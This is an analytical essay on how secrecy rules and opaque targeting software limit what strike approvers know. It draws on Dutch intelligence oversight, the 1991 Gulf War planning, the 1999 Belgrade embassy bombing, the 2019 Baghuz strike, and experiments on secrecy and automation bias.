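Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that helps another commit an internationally wrongful act is responsible for that help if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful if the helping state had done it. This knowledge is hard to show if that state sent an intelligence report abroad and never learned what the recipient did with it.

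The Netherlands has a risk-based test instead. In *Toezichtsrapport over bijdragen van de MIVD aan targeting* (2016), the CTIVD, which oversees the Dutch intelligence services, reviewed the contributions of the military intelligence service (MIVD) to targeting. It concluded that sharing intelligence is unlawful if the service accepts an "unacceptable risk" of contributing, directly or indirectly, to unlawful force. Whoever makes the final decision on a strike remains legally responsible for the strike itself.

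CTIVD wanted the MIVD to assess each foreign service in writing, including how that service's country uses force, and then to assess each transfer of information. If the information might relate to the recipient's use of force, the MIVD should state in writing that the recipient may not pass it on without permission or use it in breach of international law. Afterwards the MIVD should watch for signs that its information had contributed to an unlawful attack. If it found any, it should make inquiries and reconsider the partnership.

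Dutch law also required the MIVD to label information with its reliability or a reference to its source. This would give a foreign approver part of the minimum described above, but the MIVD could apparently also comply by citing a document that the approver cannot open. The committee said the MIVD might have to withhold information altogether, for example when it came from an unreliable source that nobody could verify.

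The committee found that the MIVD had deliberately contributed to targeting in two military missions, both times lawfully. In Afghanistan, where Dutch troops served in Uruzgan province from 2006 to 2010, it nominated members of enemy groups for the coalition's target list. The MIVD's director and the defence ministry's secretary-general had to agree to each nomination. They received a file on the person's role, the justification for an attack and its intended effect. The MIVD then sent a longer version, with an overview of the intelligence, to a Dutch commander in the field, who could put the name forward. The committee could not always trace the evidence behind the shorter files, and noted that the two officials did not receive the longer ones for their decisions. They therefore had less evidence in front of them than the commander, although they all worked for the same government. According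 to an internal MIVD evaluation, the coalition did not use force against anyone as a result of the nominations.

In the campaign against Islamic State, the MIVD instead sent regular reports on possible targets to Dutch representatives at the coalition's headquarters. The MIVD's lawyers had to check the reports before they were sent, and the reports covered possible harm to civilians where relevant. CTIVD could see what evidence the reports relied on and found that the earlier shortcomings were gone.

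The MIVD also shared information, including the identities and whereabouts of armed groups' members, with countries that were fighting those groups without direct Dutch involvement. It did not intend to help select targets, and the committee found no concrete sign that the MIVD had taken an unacceptable risk. But when the MIVD assessed partner services, it did not explicitly consider how their countries used force, and it did not record its reasoning for each transfer. The committee had no power to investigate the foreign recipients, so it couldn't tell whether any of them had used the information in a strike. The lack of signs of wrongdoing is only weak reassurance, because most of the evidence would be abroad.

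In *Brief van de Minister van Defensie*, defence minister Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) accepted the recommendations. A follow-up by CTIVD (2018) found that both Dutch services still had much work to do in assessing their main foreign partners. It found the civilian service, the AIVD, "structurally inadequate" at identifying several risks, including the risk of contributing to illegal targeting.

Even a careful supplier can't do the approver's job. CTIVD observed that often only the party carrying out an attack knows all the facts needed to judge whether it is lawful. If the approver cannot see the sources, even that party lacks some of them. Suppose the supplier knows that its informant is repeating a cousin's story, and the approver knows that there is a school next to the target. The supplier may not know about the school, and the approver does not know about the cousin. A condition that forbids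 unlawful use does not give either side the missing fact, and each may assume in good faith that the other has checked. A supplier that loses trust in the recipient can stop sharing, but the recipient would then also lose any reports showing that a target is civilian.

### Relying on software output

The same rules apply when software nominates the target. The ICRC holds that people must decide whether a target is lawful and remain responsible for that decision, whatever software they use. It sets out this view in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, alongside a study it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC's observations on the law cite nothing later than October 2023, so they predate the newest systems, but the treaty has not changed since.

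The law expects commanders to assess information from all available sources, and the ICRC accepts that software might help them do so, since a program can go through far more information than a staff can. But the ICRC considers that relying on a single output to decide whether something is a military target is unlikely to satisfy that duty. It wants users to be able to understand and challenge the output, check it against another source and take enough time to think.

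The score of 0.91 in the workshop case would fail most of these requirements. The file doesn't list the score's inputs, so the approver can't challenge the score or know whether the informant's report is a separate check on it. Under the ICRC's approach, an approver whose only other evidence was a tearline from the same informant would arguably still be relying on a single source.

To trust software in the way that the permissive view allows them to trust vetting, an approver would need evidence that the software works, such as its error rate in similar conditions. Holland Michel argues that when one system merges steps that people used to perform separately, the user may be left deciding only whether to rely on the system. The ICRC adds that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testers could not anticipate, and that an enemy can deliberately change its behaviour so that the training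 data no longer applies. A good test record is still useful, but it becomes less informative as the enemy adapts.

Designers could build some of the stricter view's minimum into the software. A program that keeps the date of each input could show the approver how old the newest and oldest inputs are. It could also list the second most probable explanation, such as "bakery", beside the most probable one. Describing the quality of the sources is harder, especially for material that no analyst has assessed. The MIVD shared some material of this kind in bulk, including communications data from conflict areas, without knowing exactly what it contained. CTIVD wanted the minister to approve such transfers explicitly because they could contribute to the use of force. If an ally's software later used that data to nominate someone as a target, even the supplier could not tell the approver how good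 the data was.

Commanders might also argue that detailed checks are not feasible if software proposes hundreds of targets a day. This is a good argument if the enemy sets the pace, for example when troops must respond to incoming rockets. It is much weaker for planned attacks, because the commander can approve fewer of them.

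## Strikes reviewed by officers outside their own country's secret compartments

When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the officers who had reviewed the target did not know that an analyst had located it by an unreliable method. The target package omitted the method, apparently because packages did not usually include such details rather than because of secrecy. Secrecy did more harm in the planning of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, where it excluded intelligence staff who might have challenged the planners' assumptions. In a 2019 American strike at Baghuz, Syria, the commander lacked accurate information, and the Army has not publicly explained why.

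One way to separate the two causes is to ask what would have happened if everyone involved had held every clearance. None of these cases is known to have depended on an ally's refusal to share its evidence.

### The closed planning cell of 1991

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, a group of Air Force planners in Washington under Colonel John Warden drew up Instant Thunder, a plan to bomb 84 targets in Iraq. A small group in Riyadh known as the Black Hole, led by Brigadier General Buster Glosson, then developed the plan into the campaign that began in January 1991. By then the target list had grown to more than 470. The fullest official account is the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), by a team of civilian and military analysts under the historian Eliot Cohen.

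The people who approved this campaign could see the plan. Glosson briefed General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American forces, as well as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary of Defense and President Bush. But the air component's own intelligence staff, who had been compiling Iraqi targets since the spring, had no access to it until 18 August, about a week after the Joint Chiefs had endorsed Instant Thunder. By then, Cohen's team found, the planners had settled the concept and wanted the intelligence staff only to supply targets. The approvers therefore received a plan that some of the people best placed to criticise it had been unable to review while it was being developed.

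The compartment around the offensive plan kept these critics out. The coalition's declared purpose that autumn was to defend Saudi Arabia, so American commanders restricted knowledge of the offensive plan even within their own headquarters. They circulated a defensive plan much more widely, which helped to hide the offensive one. The cell did admit a weather officer early on to advise on the climate, according to an Air Force document that the US Department of Defense (1996) published.

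Habit also kept planners and intelligence analysts apart. Cohen's team describes "an invisible but finite wall" that already stood between the Air Force's operations and intelligence staffs before the crisis. In an exercise shortly before the invasion, intelligence analysts tried, with little success, to warn planners that the system for assessing bomb damage was inadequate. The secrecy probably made this divide worse. Glosson's planners came to see themselves as an elite, and they kept that attitude after their cell merged in December with the one working on defensive plans.

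The closed cell still received some intelligence through its members' direct contacts in Washington. Through Warden's office, they learned that the Defense Intelligence Agency had identified three more biological weapons plants and 17 storage bunkers. But planners who rely on private contacts have to know what to ask, and they may miss a question that an analyst could notice by reading the whole plan.

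Cohen's team gives Iraq's Scud missiles as the clearest example of what went wrong. American intelligence estimated that Iraq had between 22 and 37 mobile launchers, but the planners ignored them and how Iraq meant to use them. Analysts who realised that the planners had bypassed them seem to have stopped volunteering information. If so, the compartment also kept the planners from learning what analysts outside it knew.

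Admitting the analysts earlier may not have changed much. In June 1990, before any closed cell existed, the air component's intelligence staff had produced their own list of 218 targets in Iraq and Kuwait. It included seven fixed Scud launchers and no mobile ones. The United States had designed its satellites to watch Soviet missile fields, and they were poorly suited to searching a desert for vehicles. If the analysts had been admitted earlier, the planners might have expected attacks from mobile launchers, but they probably still wouldn't have known where to bomb.

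Other gaps were unrelated to who could read the plan. The intelligence staff lacked adequate images of 128 of their 218 targets, and some of their images dated from 1973. They may have missed a nuclear site at Al Qaim because its record in the main target database lacked a nuclear code, so even an officer cleared to read every record could have searched for nuclear sites without finding it. Defectors, United Nations inspectors and further intelligence work revealed most of the additional nuclear sites only after the war.

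The US Air Force survey's case against the closed cell concerns weak assumptions in a campaign plan. It shows that a compartment can leave even an approver inside it worse informed, because fewer people can object. It does not show that an officer with more access would have stopped a particular mistaken strike.

### How the Chinese embassy became a target

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The intended target, about 300 metres away, was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military.

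The CIA had nominated the directorate and knew its street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but none of the three maps its officers used showed the building. In *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, Pickering (1999) explained to the Chinese government how an intelligence officer had tried to find it. The officer marked two hotels and a party headquarters whose addresses he knew, about a mile to the east, and drew parallel lines from them to Bulevar Umetnosti. He wrongly assumed that house numbers ran the same way on parallel streets. The American military teaches this technique to soldiers who need a rough position on the ground, but it isn't accurate enough to locate one office building for a precision bomb.

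Several groups could have caught the error. CIA director George Tenet told a House committee in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999) that the nomination had been reviewed at three CIA meetings. Nobody at those meetings explained the method or asked about it. The package then went to the US military's European Command and the Joint Staff without a warning that the location was uncertain, and reviewers there assumed it was correct.

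John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, gave the Defense Department's view in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999). He said that senior officers did not normally question how analysts had located a target. They asked whether it was legitimate, how striking it served the campaign's aims and what else the bombs might damage. He believed they would have questioned the location in this case if the target folder had described how analysts found it.

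### Why secrecy was probably not the cause

Neither Hamre nor Tenet blamed secrecy for the method's absence from the folder. That alone proves little, because both were speaking in public and Hamre said he could not give some details of target development for security reasons. There is stronger evidence that secrecy wasn't the cause. The technique was ordinary map-reading, and describing it would not have exposed an informant or an intercept. Reviewers inside the CIA didn't hear about it either, although the officer who had used it also worked in intelligence. Hamre suggested describing the method in the folder, with stricter standards for city offices than for large, distinctive structures such as refineries. He didn't propose admitting anyone to a compartment or changing a classification.

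The CIA did not normally assemble a complete target package with coordinates on its own, and it had no written guidelines for the officers who did so. *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) reported that this was the only target the agency picked in the campaign. Reviewers were used to accurate locations, so they trusted this one. Their trust was reasonable in general, since Hamre knew of no other such mistake among more than 900 targets. But analysts had found the other locations by other methods, so the good record was poor evidence for this one, and nothing in the package showed reviewers that it was different.

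Later checks repeated the error. European Command compared the coordinates in the package with those in a database, but an analyst had put the same coordinates there, so the two were bound to match. The databases that staff searched for nearby embassies still had this one at its pre-1996 address, some four miles away, and were partly copies of one another. If each of three databases has a 20% chance of missing an embassy's move, and different people compile them independently, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If two of them are copies of the first, the chance stays at 20%. (These figures are only illustrative.)

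The embassy's real address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list, and American officials had visited the building. Pickering said that after European Command submitted the package, it mistakenly received no review outside the Defense Department. An outside review might have reached someone who had been to the embassy. Tenet thought the press's emphasis on the out-of-date map missed the larger problem, because city maps go out of date almost at once and reviewers depend on the databases to catch mistakes.

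### The officer who had doubts

Knowing the method would probably have changed the decision, though Hamre's view of what senior officers would have done comes with hindsight. Once they had asked how reliable the location was, they could have found someone who knew the area without much difficulty. Any serious doubt about the building was a reason to wait, even if no one suspected it was an embassy.

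One officer doubted that the building was the directorate's, but the strike went ahead. He had come across the nomination by chance and remembered information that put the directorate a block away. On 4 May he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples. That evening he found information that tended to support his suspicion, but he left for training before passing it on. He returned on 7 May to learn that the building was on that night's list. When he called Naples again, the bomber was already on its way, and the officers there understood him to mean that the building belonged to the directorate and was still a legitimate target.

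Secrecy might have contributed, because the officer had not known that the directorate was on the target list, and wider circulation of the list might have given his concern more urgency. But he had reached the right office three days before the attack, so lack of access did not stop him from raising the problem. Tenet said that the concern never reached senior managers who might have been able to intervene. If the package had included a sentence about the method, the approvers would have seen the doubt without depending on one man's memory and phone calls.

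### The commander's information at Baghuz

On 18 March 2019, the Syrian Democratic Forces asked for air support after Islamic State fighters counterattacked them near Baghuz. An American ground force commander authorised the strikes after repeatedly receiving confirmation that no civilians were in the area, but civilians were within the blast radius. General Michael Garrett later led a review, which he summarised in US Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022). His committee of 20 people examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video.

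Garrett found that the commander had, through no fault of his own, relied on data that was "not fully accurate", and that some information had not been available to him at the time. The public summary doesn't identify this information or explain why he lacked it. It might have been in a compartment he couldn't access. Another unit with a better view of the ground might have failed to pass it on. Or investigators might have obtained it only after the strikes, in which case changing his access wouldn't have helped.

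Garrett recommended refining processes and improving command systems to give better situational awareness, and reviewing command relationships so that different organisations would have a common understanding. These recommendations are weak evidence that the problem was more one of ordinary communication than of secrecy, because the same changes could also help units that secrecy rules had kept apart.

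Accurate information about the civilians would probably have affected the decision, because the commander was told several times that none were present and Garrett found clear evidence that the commander was concerned about harming civilians. He might have waited or chosen a different weapon, or he might still have gone ahead, since partner troops were under attack and the law of war does not forbid every strike that endangers civilians. Garrett judged him by what he knew at the time and found no violation of the law of war or the rules of engagement. That finding does not establish whether someone else in the American government already had the accurate information.

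The Army and the press disagree mostly about what happened after the strike. Human Rights Watch (2022) summarised a November 2021 New York Times investigation, which found that the strike had killed dozens of civilians and that people in the Defense Department had acted to cover this up. According to *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (Just Security), US Central Command first publicly acknowledged the strikes, including 80 casualties, after the reporters sent it their findings. Garrett confirmed that officials submitted reports late and failed to take the steps that would have put the case in reports to Congress. But he found no evidence that anyone did this to conceal the strikes, and he considered some of the claims behind the allegations inaccurate or false.

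There is also a dispute about who died. Inkstick, an American magazine on foreign policy and security, cited a New York Times report that, according to the review, most of the dead were probably Islamic State fighters. The magazine objected that the entire investigation was classified and that the public had only a two-page summary. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the reporters' evidence with the video and documents that Garrett used, or find out whether secrecy misled the commander.

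### Which failures an open system would have prevented

Giving every reviewer every clearance would have had very different effects on these failures.

| Failure | Would full clearances have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| The air component's intelligence staff joined the 1991 planning late | Probably, though the older divide between the staffs would have remained |
| The 1991 planners ignored mobile Scud launchers | Perhaps, but the launchers would still have been hard to find |
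| Intelligence staff may have missed the nuclear site at Al Qaim | No, if the cause was a missing database code |
| Belgrade reviewers did not know how the analyst had located the building | Almost certainly not |
| Databases had the Chinese embassy at its old address | No |
| The Baghuz commander relied on inaccurate data | Unknown |

On this evidence, secrecy clearly caused only the intelligence staff's late start, though it may have contributed to the planners' mistake about the Scuds. The embassy bombing would almost certainly have happened in an open system too, if people had packaged targets the same way and maintained their databases as badly.

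The remedies also differ. Requiring every package to state how analysts located the target would have supplied the missing method in the Belgrade case at almost no risk to any source. It would not have helped the intelligence staff in 1991, who needed access to the plan early enough to change it. An approver who can't tell which problem they have can start by asking how the analyst located the target, since even a refusal shows that a restriction exists.

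These cases can't show how often secrecy leads to mistaken strikes. The American government could explain the embassy bombing in detail within weeks, partly because the method that failed was not secret. If the cause had been an intercept the approver was not allowed to read, officials would have had good reason to say much less. Failures caused by secrecy are therefore probably underrepresented among the cases outsiders can study.

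## Experiments on how people judge secret information and machine advice

Researchers can plant a mistaken nomination in an experiment and count how many people approve it, which nobody can do with real strikes. Experiments so far suggest that people rate information slightly more highly when they think it was secret, and that American officer cadets follow bad advice from software less often than civilians of a similar age. Neither finding shows how approvers behave when they cannot see the evidence. Participants in the main secrecy experiments read the whole document, and the main findings on cadets come from rounds in which they could check the advice.

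### Whether secrecy makes information more convincing

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) proposed that people use secrecy as a shortcut for judging quality. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) summarises the three reasons Travers and colleagues gave for this: secret information is sometimes better, people learn from everyday gossip that secrets are worth hearing, and governments act as if their secrets are valuable.

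In one experiment, participants read two real American policy papers from 1995 about whether to stop Belarus selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The researchers randomly chose one paper to describe as previously classified and said the other had always been public. Van Boven and Judd reported in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times that most participants found the "classified" paper more accurate and better reasoned, whichever one it was, so the papers' content can't explain the preference.

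In another experiment, participants read a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had been secret rated it as more accurate and useful, and thought the National Security Council had acted more wisely on it. If approvers react the same way, a secret marking could make them more confident in both the report and the strike.

The effect was small, at least in the experiment for which Richey gives averages. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the quality of secret information at 7.46 and of public information at 6.93, a difference of about 5% of the scale's range. Richey calls this difference significant at the 5% level, but she gives a p-value of 0.24, which would not be significant. It is probably a misprint for 0.024. She also reports a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of the information and ratings of the decision, with a p-value of 0.003. Under the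 usual test, those two figures imply about 50 participants, too few to measure such a correlation precisely.

Dick Heuer, one of Richey's readers, objected that preferring secret information is a mistake only if secret information is no more reliable than public information. This is a good objection to calling the preference a bias, since someone who has usually found secret reports to be better could reasonably trust a new one somewhat more. But an approver should give little weight to the secrecy marking itself, because an informant who is often wrong needs as much protection as one who is usually right.

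*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) extends the idea to people who don't know who is speaking. It uses two survey experiments to argue that statements by unnamed officials can raise public support for using force, because people infer that the policy will succeed. This is closer to the position of an approver who reads "a reliable source reports", but the participants were members of the public judging a policy, not a factual claim such as whether a building was a rocket workshop.

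*Seduced by Secrecy – Perplexed by Complexity* (Pedersen and Jansen, 2019) examines how secret and open sources affect the credibility of intelligence and analysts' confidence. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts to judge information rated under the Admiralty Code, which grades a source's reliability separately from the credibility of its report. An approver may receive similar ratings in place of the evidence, but the experiments varied the ratings and didn't compare people who had only a rating with people who could read the underlying report.

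### Advice from software and from people

People can trust software too much, which researchers call automation bias, or too little, which they call algorithm aversion. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser was described as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was correct.

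Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI. But the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so not all of these changes show excessive trust.

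Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main test used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

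In those rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages understate the risk because they include the trials in which the AI was right, about half of the total. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Military training might explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of their practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also took part earlier, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools. The researchers accept that they cannot prove training caused the difference.

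Their other main finding is that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials (229 of 516), but most of these "rejections" were probably cadets who agreed with the AI and kept their answer. The AI would have given correct advice in only about 258 trials. If the cadets were as accurate as in practice, they had already given the right answer in about 199 of those, which leaves only about 59 in which they had correct advice to reject. The finding therefore probably doesn't show widespread distrust of software.

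The cadets responded more to assurances about the adviser than to whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The rates for AI and human advisers were almost the same, at 6.5% and 6.1%. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they designed the "extensively tested" adviser to be wrong as often as the other one. The cadets couldn't have known this, so it was reasonable for them to believe the description. An approver who receives an assurance instead of an error rate would also have little way to tell whether the adviser is more accurate.

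### When participants could not check the advice

In the five harder rounds, the researchers hid more of the aircraft, sometimes covering one of its three identifying features completely, so participants could not tell whether the advice was right. The adviser was still sometimes an AI and sometimes a person. These rounds therefore vary both the visible evidence and the source of the advice, and they are the closest of these experiments to an approver's situation. Kahn and colleagues left them out of their analysis of automation bias, which made sense for their purpose, because following advice that you can't check isn't necessarily excessive trust. But an approver who can't see the evidence has to decide whether to follow such advice.

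Horowitz and Kahn's results for the nine countries give a hint of what such an analysis might find. An increase in difficulty appears to have raised the rate of changed answers by about 3.5 percentage points with an AI adviser and 4.1 with a human one. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference between them could easily be chance. On this evidence, people rely more on advice when they can see less, whether the advice comes from software or a person.

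This is weak evidence about approvers. The measure of difficulty combines hidden features with shorter time limits, the harder rounds always came last, and the figures mix good advice with bad. The participants also had no reason to think anyone was withholding a clearer picture from them. An approver may know that other people have read the report and refused to share it, which could make the approver more trusting or more suspicious. Kahn and colleagues could at least analyse the harder rounds separately with their existing data.

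### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary both the evidence and the adviser. Officers would judge target packages like the one for the workshop. Each package would have four versions, and different officers would see different versions.

| | An analyst makes the nomination | Software makes the nomination |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown | The reports and a one-line conclusion | The same reports and conclusion |
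| Evidence withheld | The conclusion only | The conclusion only |

Some nominations would be wrong, and their reports would contain a flaw that a careful reader could find, such as an informant who has never been inside the building. Every version of the reports would carry the same secret marking, so any difference between the rows would come from withholding the evidence rather than from the label. Officers would see the same error rate for the analyst and the software. The packages would contain no hidden overlap between sources, which needs a separate test. As in real operations, officers could approve the strike, refuse it or ask for more information.

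If the one-line conclusions for correct and wrong nominations look alike, officers who see nothing else must approve both at about the same rate. Suppose officers who can read the reports approve 90% of correct nominations and 20% of wrong ones. If they still approve 90% without the reports, they will approve 90% of the wrong nominations too. If they approve only 20%, they will approve no more wrong nominations than before but turn down 80% of the correct ones. The different views about approvers therefore lead to different predictions about the approval rate without the reports.

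| View | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Approvers add little to the specialists' judgement | Officers miss most of the planted flaws even when they can read the reports |
| Secrecy reassures approvers | Officers approve more nominations of both kinds when the evidence is withheld |
| Approvers become cautious when they know evidence is withheld | Officers approve fewer nominations of both kinds, or ask more questions |
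| Approvers trust software too much when they cannot check it | Withholding the evidence raises approvals more for software than for an analyst |
| Approvers distrust software that they cannot check | Withholding the evidence raises approvals less, or lowers them more, for software than for an analyst |
| Approvers go by the adviser's record | Withholding has the same effect for software and an analyst, because their error rates are the same |

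These views can be partly right at the same time. For instance, secrecy might reassure an approver about an analyst's nomination even if that approver distrusts software.

*Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments on how redactions in official documents affect belief in a well-known conspiracy theory. Readers might take missing text as evidence of a cover-up, and officers might similarly grow more cautious when information is withheld. Officers would probably react less strongly than those readers, because they work with secrets and know the ordinary reasons for withholding them. The prediction of greater caution also applies only to officers who know that something is missing. Researchers could test the effect of knowing by telling half of the officers in the "withheld" versions that other reports exist, and telling the rest nothing.

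Suppose that officers who can read the reports approve 20% of wrong nominations, whether the analyst or the software made them, and that without the reports they approve 60% of the analyst's and 70% of the software's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that ten-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 600 decisions on wrong nominations in each of its four versions, or 2,400 in all. About 300 officers could supply these by judging eight wrong nominations each. But if only one nomination in ten was wrong, each officer would have to read 80 packages. Making half of them wrong would cut this to 16, but the officers might start to expect mistakes, and real nominations are probably right much more than half the time.

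A smaller experiment could use only the versions without evidence. Researchers could pool decisions on correct and wrong nominations, since officers could not tell them apart. Detecting the same ten-point difference would take about 700 decisions, or ten each from 70 officers. This would show whether officers trust software more than an analyst when they can check neither, but not how many mistakes they would have caught by reading the reports.

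## How withheld evidence and machine-generated nominations affect each other

Withheld evidence and opaque software are a worse problem together, mainly because each blocks the usual remedy for the other. An approver who doubts a machine score would normally ask what it is based on, but secrecy rules may forbid an answer. Even an approver with access to every compartment could read the reports and still not learn how the software used them.

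There are documented cases of intelligence analysts mistaking one source for several, and written rules require secrecy markings to be carried from old documents into new ones. How often such problems distort machine-generated nominations has to be inferred, because militaries keep much about these systems secret. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) admit in *Stop Saying "AI"* that discussing some of these systems takes "educated guesswork".

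### Counting one report twice

In the workshop example, leaving aside the image and the intercept, suppose analysts initially put the chance that the workshop makes rockets at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The ally's report is four times as likely to arrive if the workshop makes rockets as if it doesn't, so it multiplies the odds by 4. Based on the software's record on other targets, the approver thinks a score as high as 0.91 multiplies the odds by 6. If the report and the score are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 6 = 6, or a probability of 86%.

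But if the software based its score only on the ally's report, the score adds no evidence, and the correct figure is 50%. The approver would think there was a one in seven chance of bombing a harmless building, when the real chance was one in two.

The score may also rest only partly on the report. A score computed from one report can't be stronger evidence than the report itself, so a factor of 6 suggests that the software usually uses other evidence too. It may have combined the report with records of traffic to the building, worth a factor of 1.5 on their own. The 6 would then be right, but it would already include the report's 4.

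| What the score is based on | Correct odds | Chance that the workshop makes rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence independent of the report | 0.25 × 4 × 6 = 6 | 86% |
| The report and the traffic records | 0.25 × 4 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 60% |
| The report alone | 0.25 × 4 = 1 | 50% |

The package looks the same in all three cases. The software may have logged that it used the report, but under originator control the ally decides who can learn this.

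An approver could be cautious and count only the stronger of the two items, which gives 60%. Engineers do something similar when they combine sensor readings. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that treating two data streams as independent when one already contains the other gives overconfident results. It recommends conservative methods that work without knowing the overlap but are somewhat less precise. An approver who counted only the stronger item would turn down good nominations when the report and the score really were independent.

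American analysts made this mistake before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and software did not cause it. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found in *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* that clandestine reports "too often used different descriptions for the same source", so analysts thought they had more corroboration than they did. Some of the sources belonged to foreign services and the Americans had no access to them, and some key information from those services turned out to be false. The review covered national assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes, not strikes, and carelessness could have produced the varying descriptions as easily as secrecy.

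Software probably makes it harder to notice when pieces of evidence overlap. Two reports that describe a workshop in similar words might make a reader suspicious, but a score of 0.91 has no wording to compare. An approver can also telephone a human analyst and ask whether they used the ally's report. A yes or no would be enough and might reveal very little, but nobody can give that answer for a score unless the software kept a record of its inputs.

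Sources often overlap only partly. Two informants in one village hear the same rumours, but each also sees things the other doesn't. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for how many independent sources such a group counts as. If the sources' errors are normally distributed with the same variance, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then k sources count as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, two sources count as 1.33, ten count as 1.8, and no number of them counts as more than two. An approver who learns that 40 reports support a nomination therefore still needs to know how the reports are related.

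Shao and colleagues found that trying to solve this by telling the software to count each source once can backfire. They gave four language models 2,976 artificial problems where two sources each made three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers told the models how strongly one source's reports tended to err together, so every problem had an exact answer.

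When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction, but with it they discarded good evidence and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to apply the rule precisely, yet its answers improved slightly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports erred independently and better when the reports were copies of each other. The right correction depends on the model and on how much the sources overlap. Shao and colleagues supplied the degree of overlap, but an ally could refuse to disclose it to whoever sets up the targeting software.

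### Markings that pass from inputs to outputs

Someone who writes a new document from secret ones normally has to carry over their markings. In 2025 the National Security Agency and partners including Australia's signals agency issued similar advice for AI, as part of guidance on securing the data that AI systems use. The guidance recommends classifying a system's inputs and outputs at the same level, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). It covers sensitive data generally, not just state secrets.

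If an explanation draws on several compartments, only people admitted to all of them can read it. Suppose a headquarters has 200 officers with Top Secret clearances, and each compartment admits half of them, independently of the others. An explanation that draws on one compartment has 100 possible readers, one that draws on three has 25, and one that draws on six has about three. In practice, the same people tend to be admitted to many compartments, so the number would fall more slowly. Still, a system that combines more secrets than any analyst could read will be one of the hardest to explain to an approver.

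The score itself can be shared more widely. Strictly, it inherits the same restrictions, but an official may decide that a number alone reveals nothing sensitive and release it, so the whole coalition could see the 0.91. Shorter outputs are generally easier to release, so approvers are likely to receive scores without the reasons for them. This is an inference from how the rules work, though tearlines already have much the same effect on written reports.

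Inherited markings also weaken a popular remedy for opaque software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want the Pentagon to preserve human-readable records of a system's reasoning. They also describe an imaginary system that gives a confidence level and sourcing for each target on its list. Such records would help a fully cleared officer and later investigators. But if the reasoning behind the 0.91 mentions the informant's report, the record carries that report's restrictions, and the coalition officer from outside the Five Eyes would again see only a tearline.

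Markings are harder still to apply to what a model has learned in training. Feldman (2026) argues in *The Collection Fallacy* that American intelligence rules assume information moves in "discrete, traceable units" that officials can tag and delete, and that AI breaks this assumption. A program that looks up reports when it scores a target can log which ones it used, but when a model has been trained on thousands of reports, there may be no way to tell which of them shaped a particular score. The model's owner could mark every output as strictly as the most secret training document, which would keep most approvers from seeing any outputs, or could ignore the training data when marking outputs and risk a leak.

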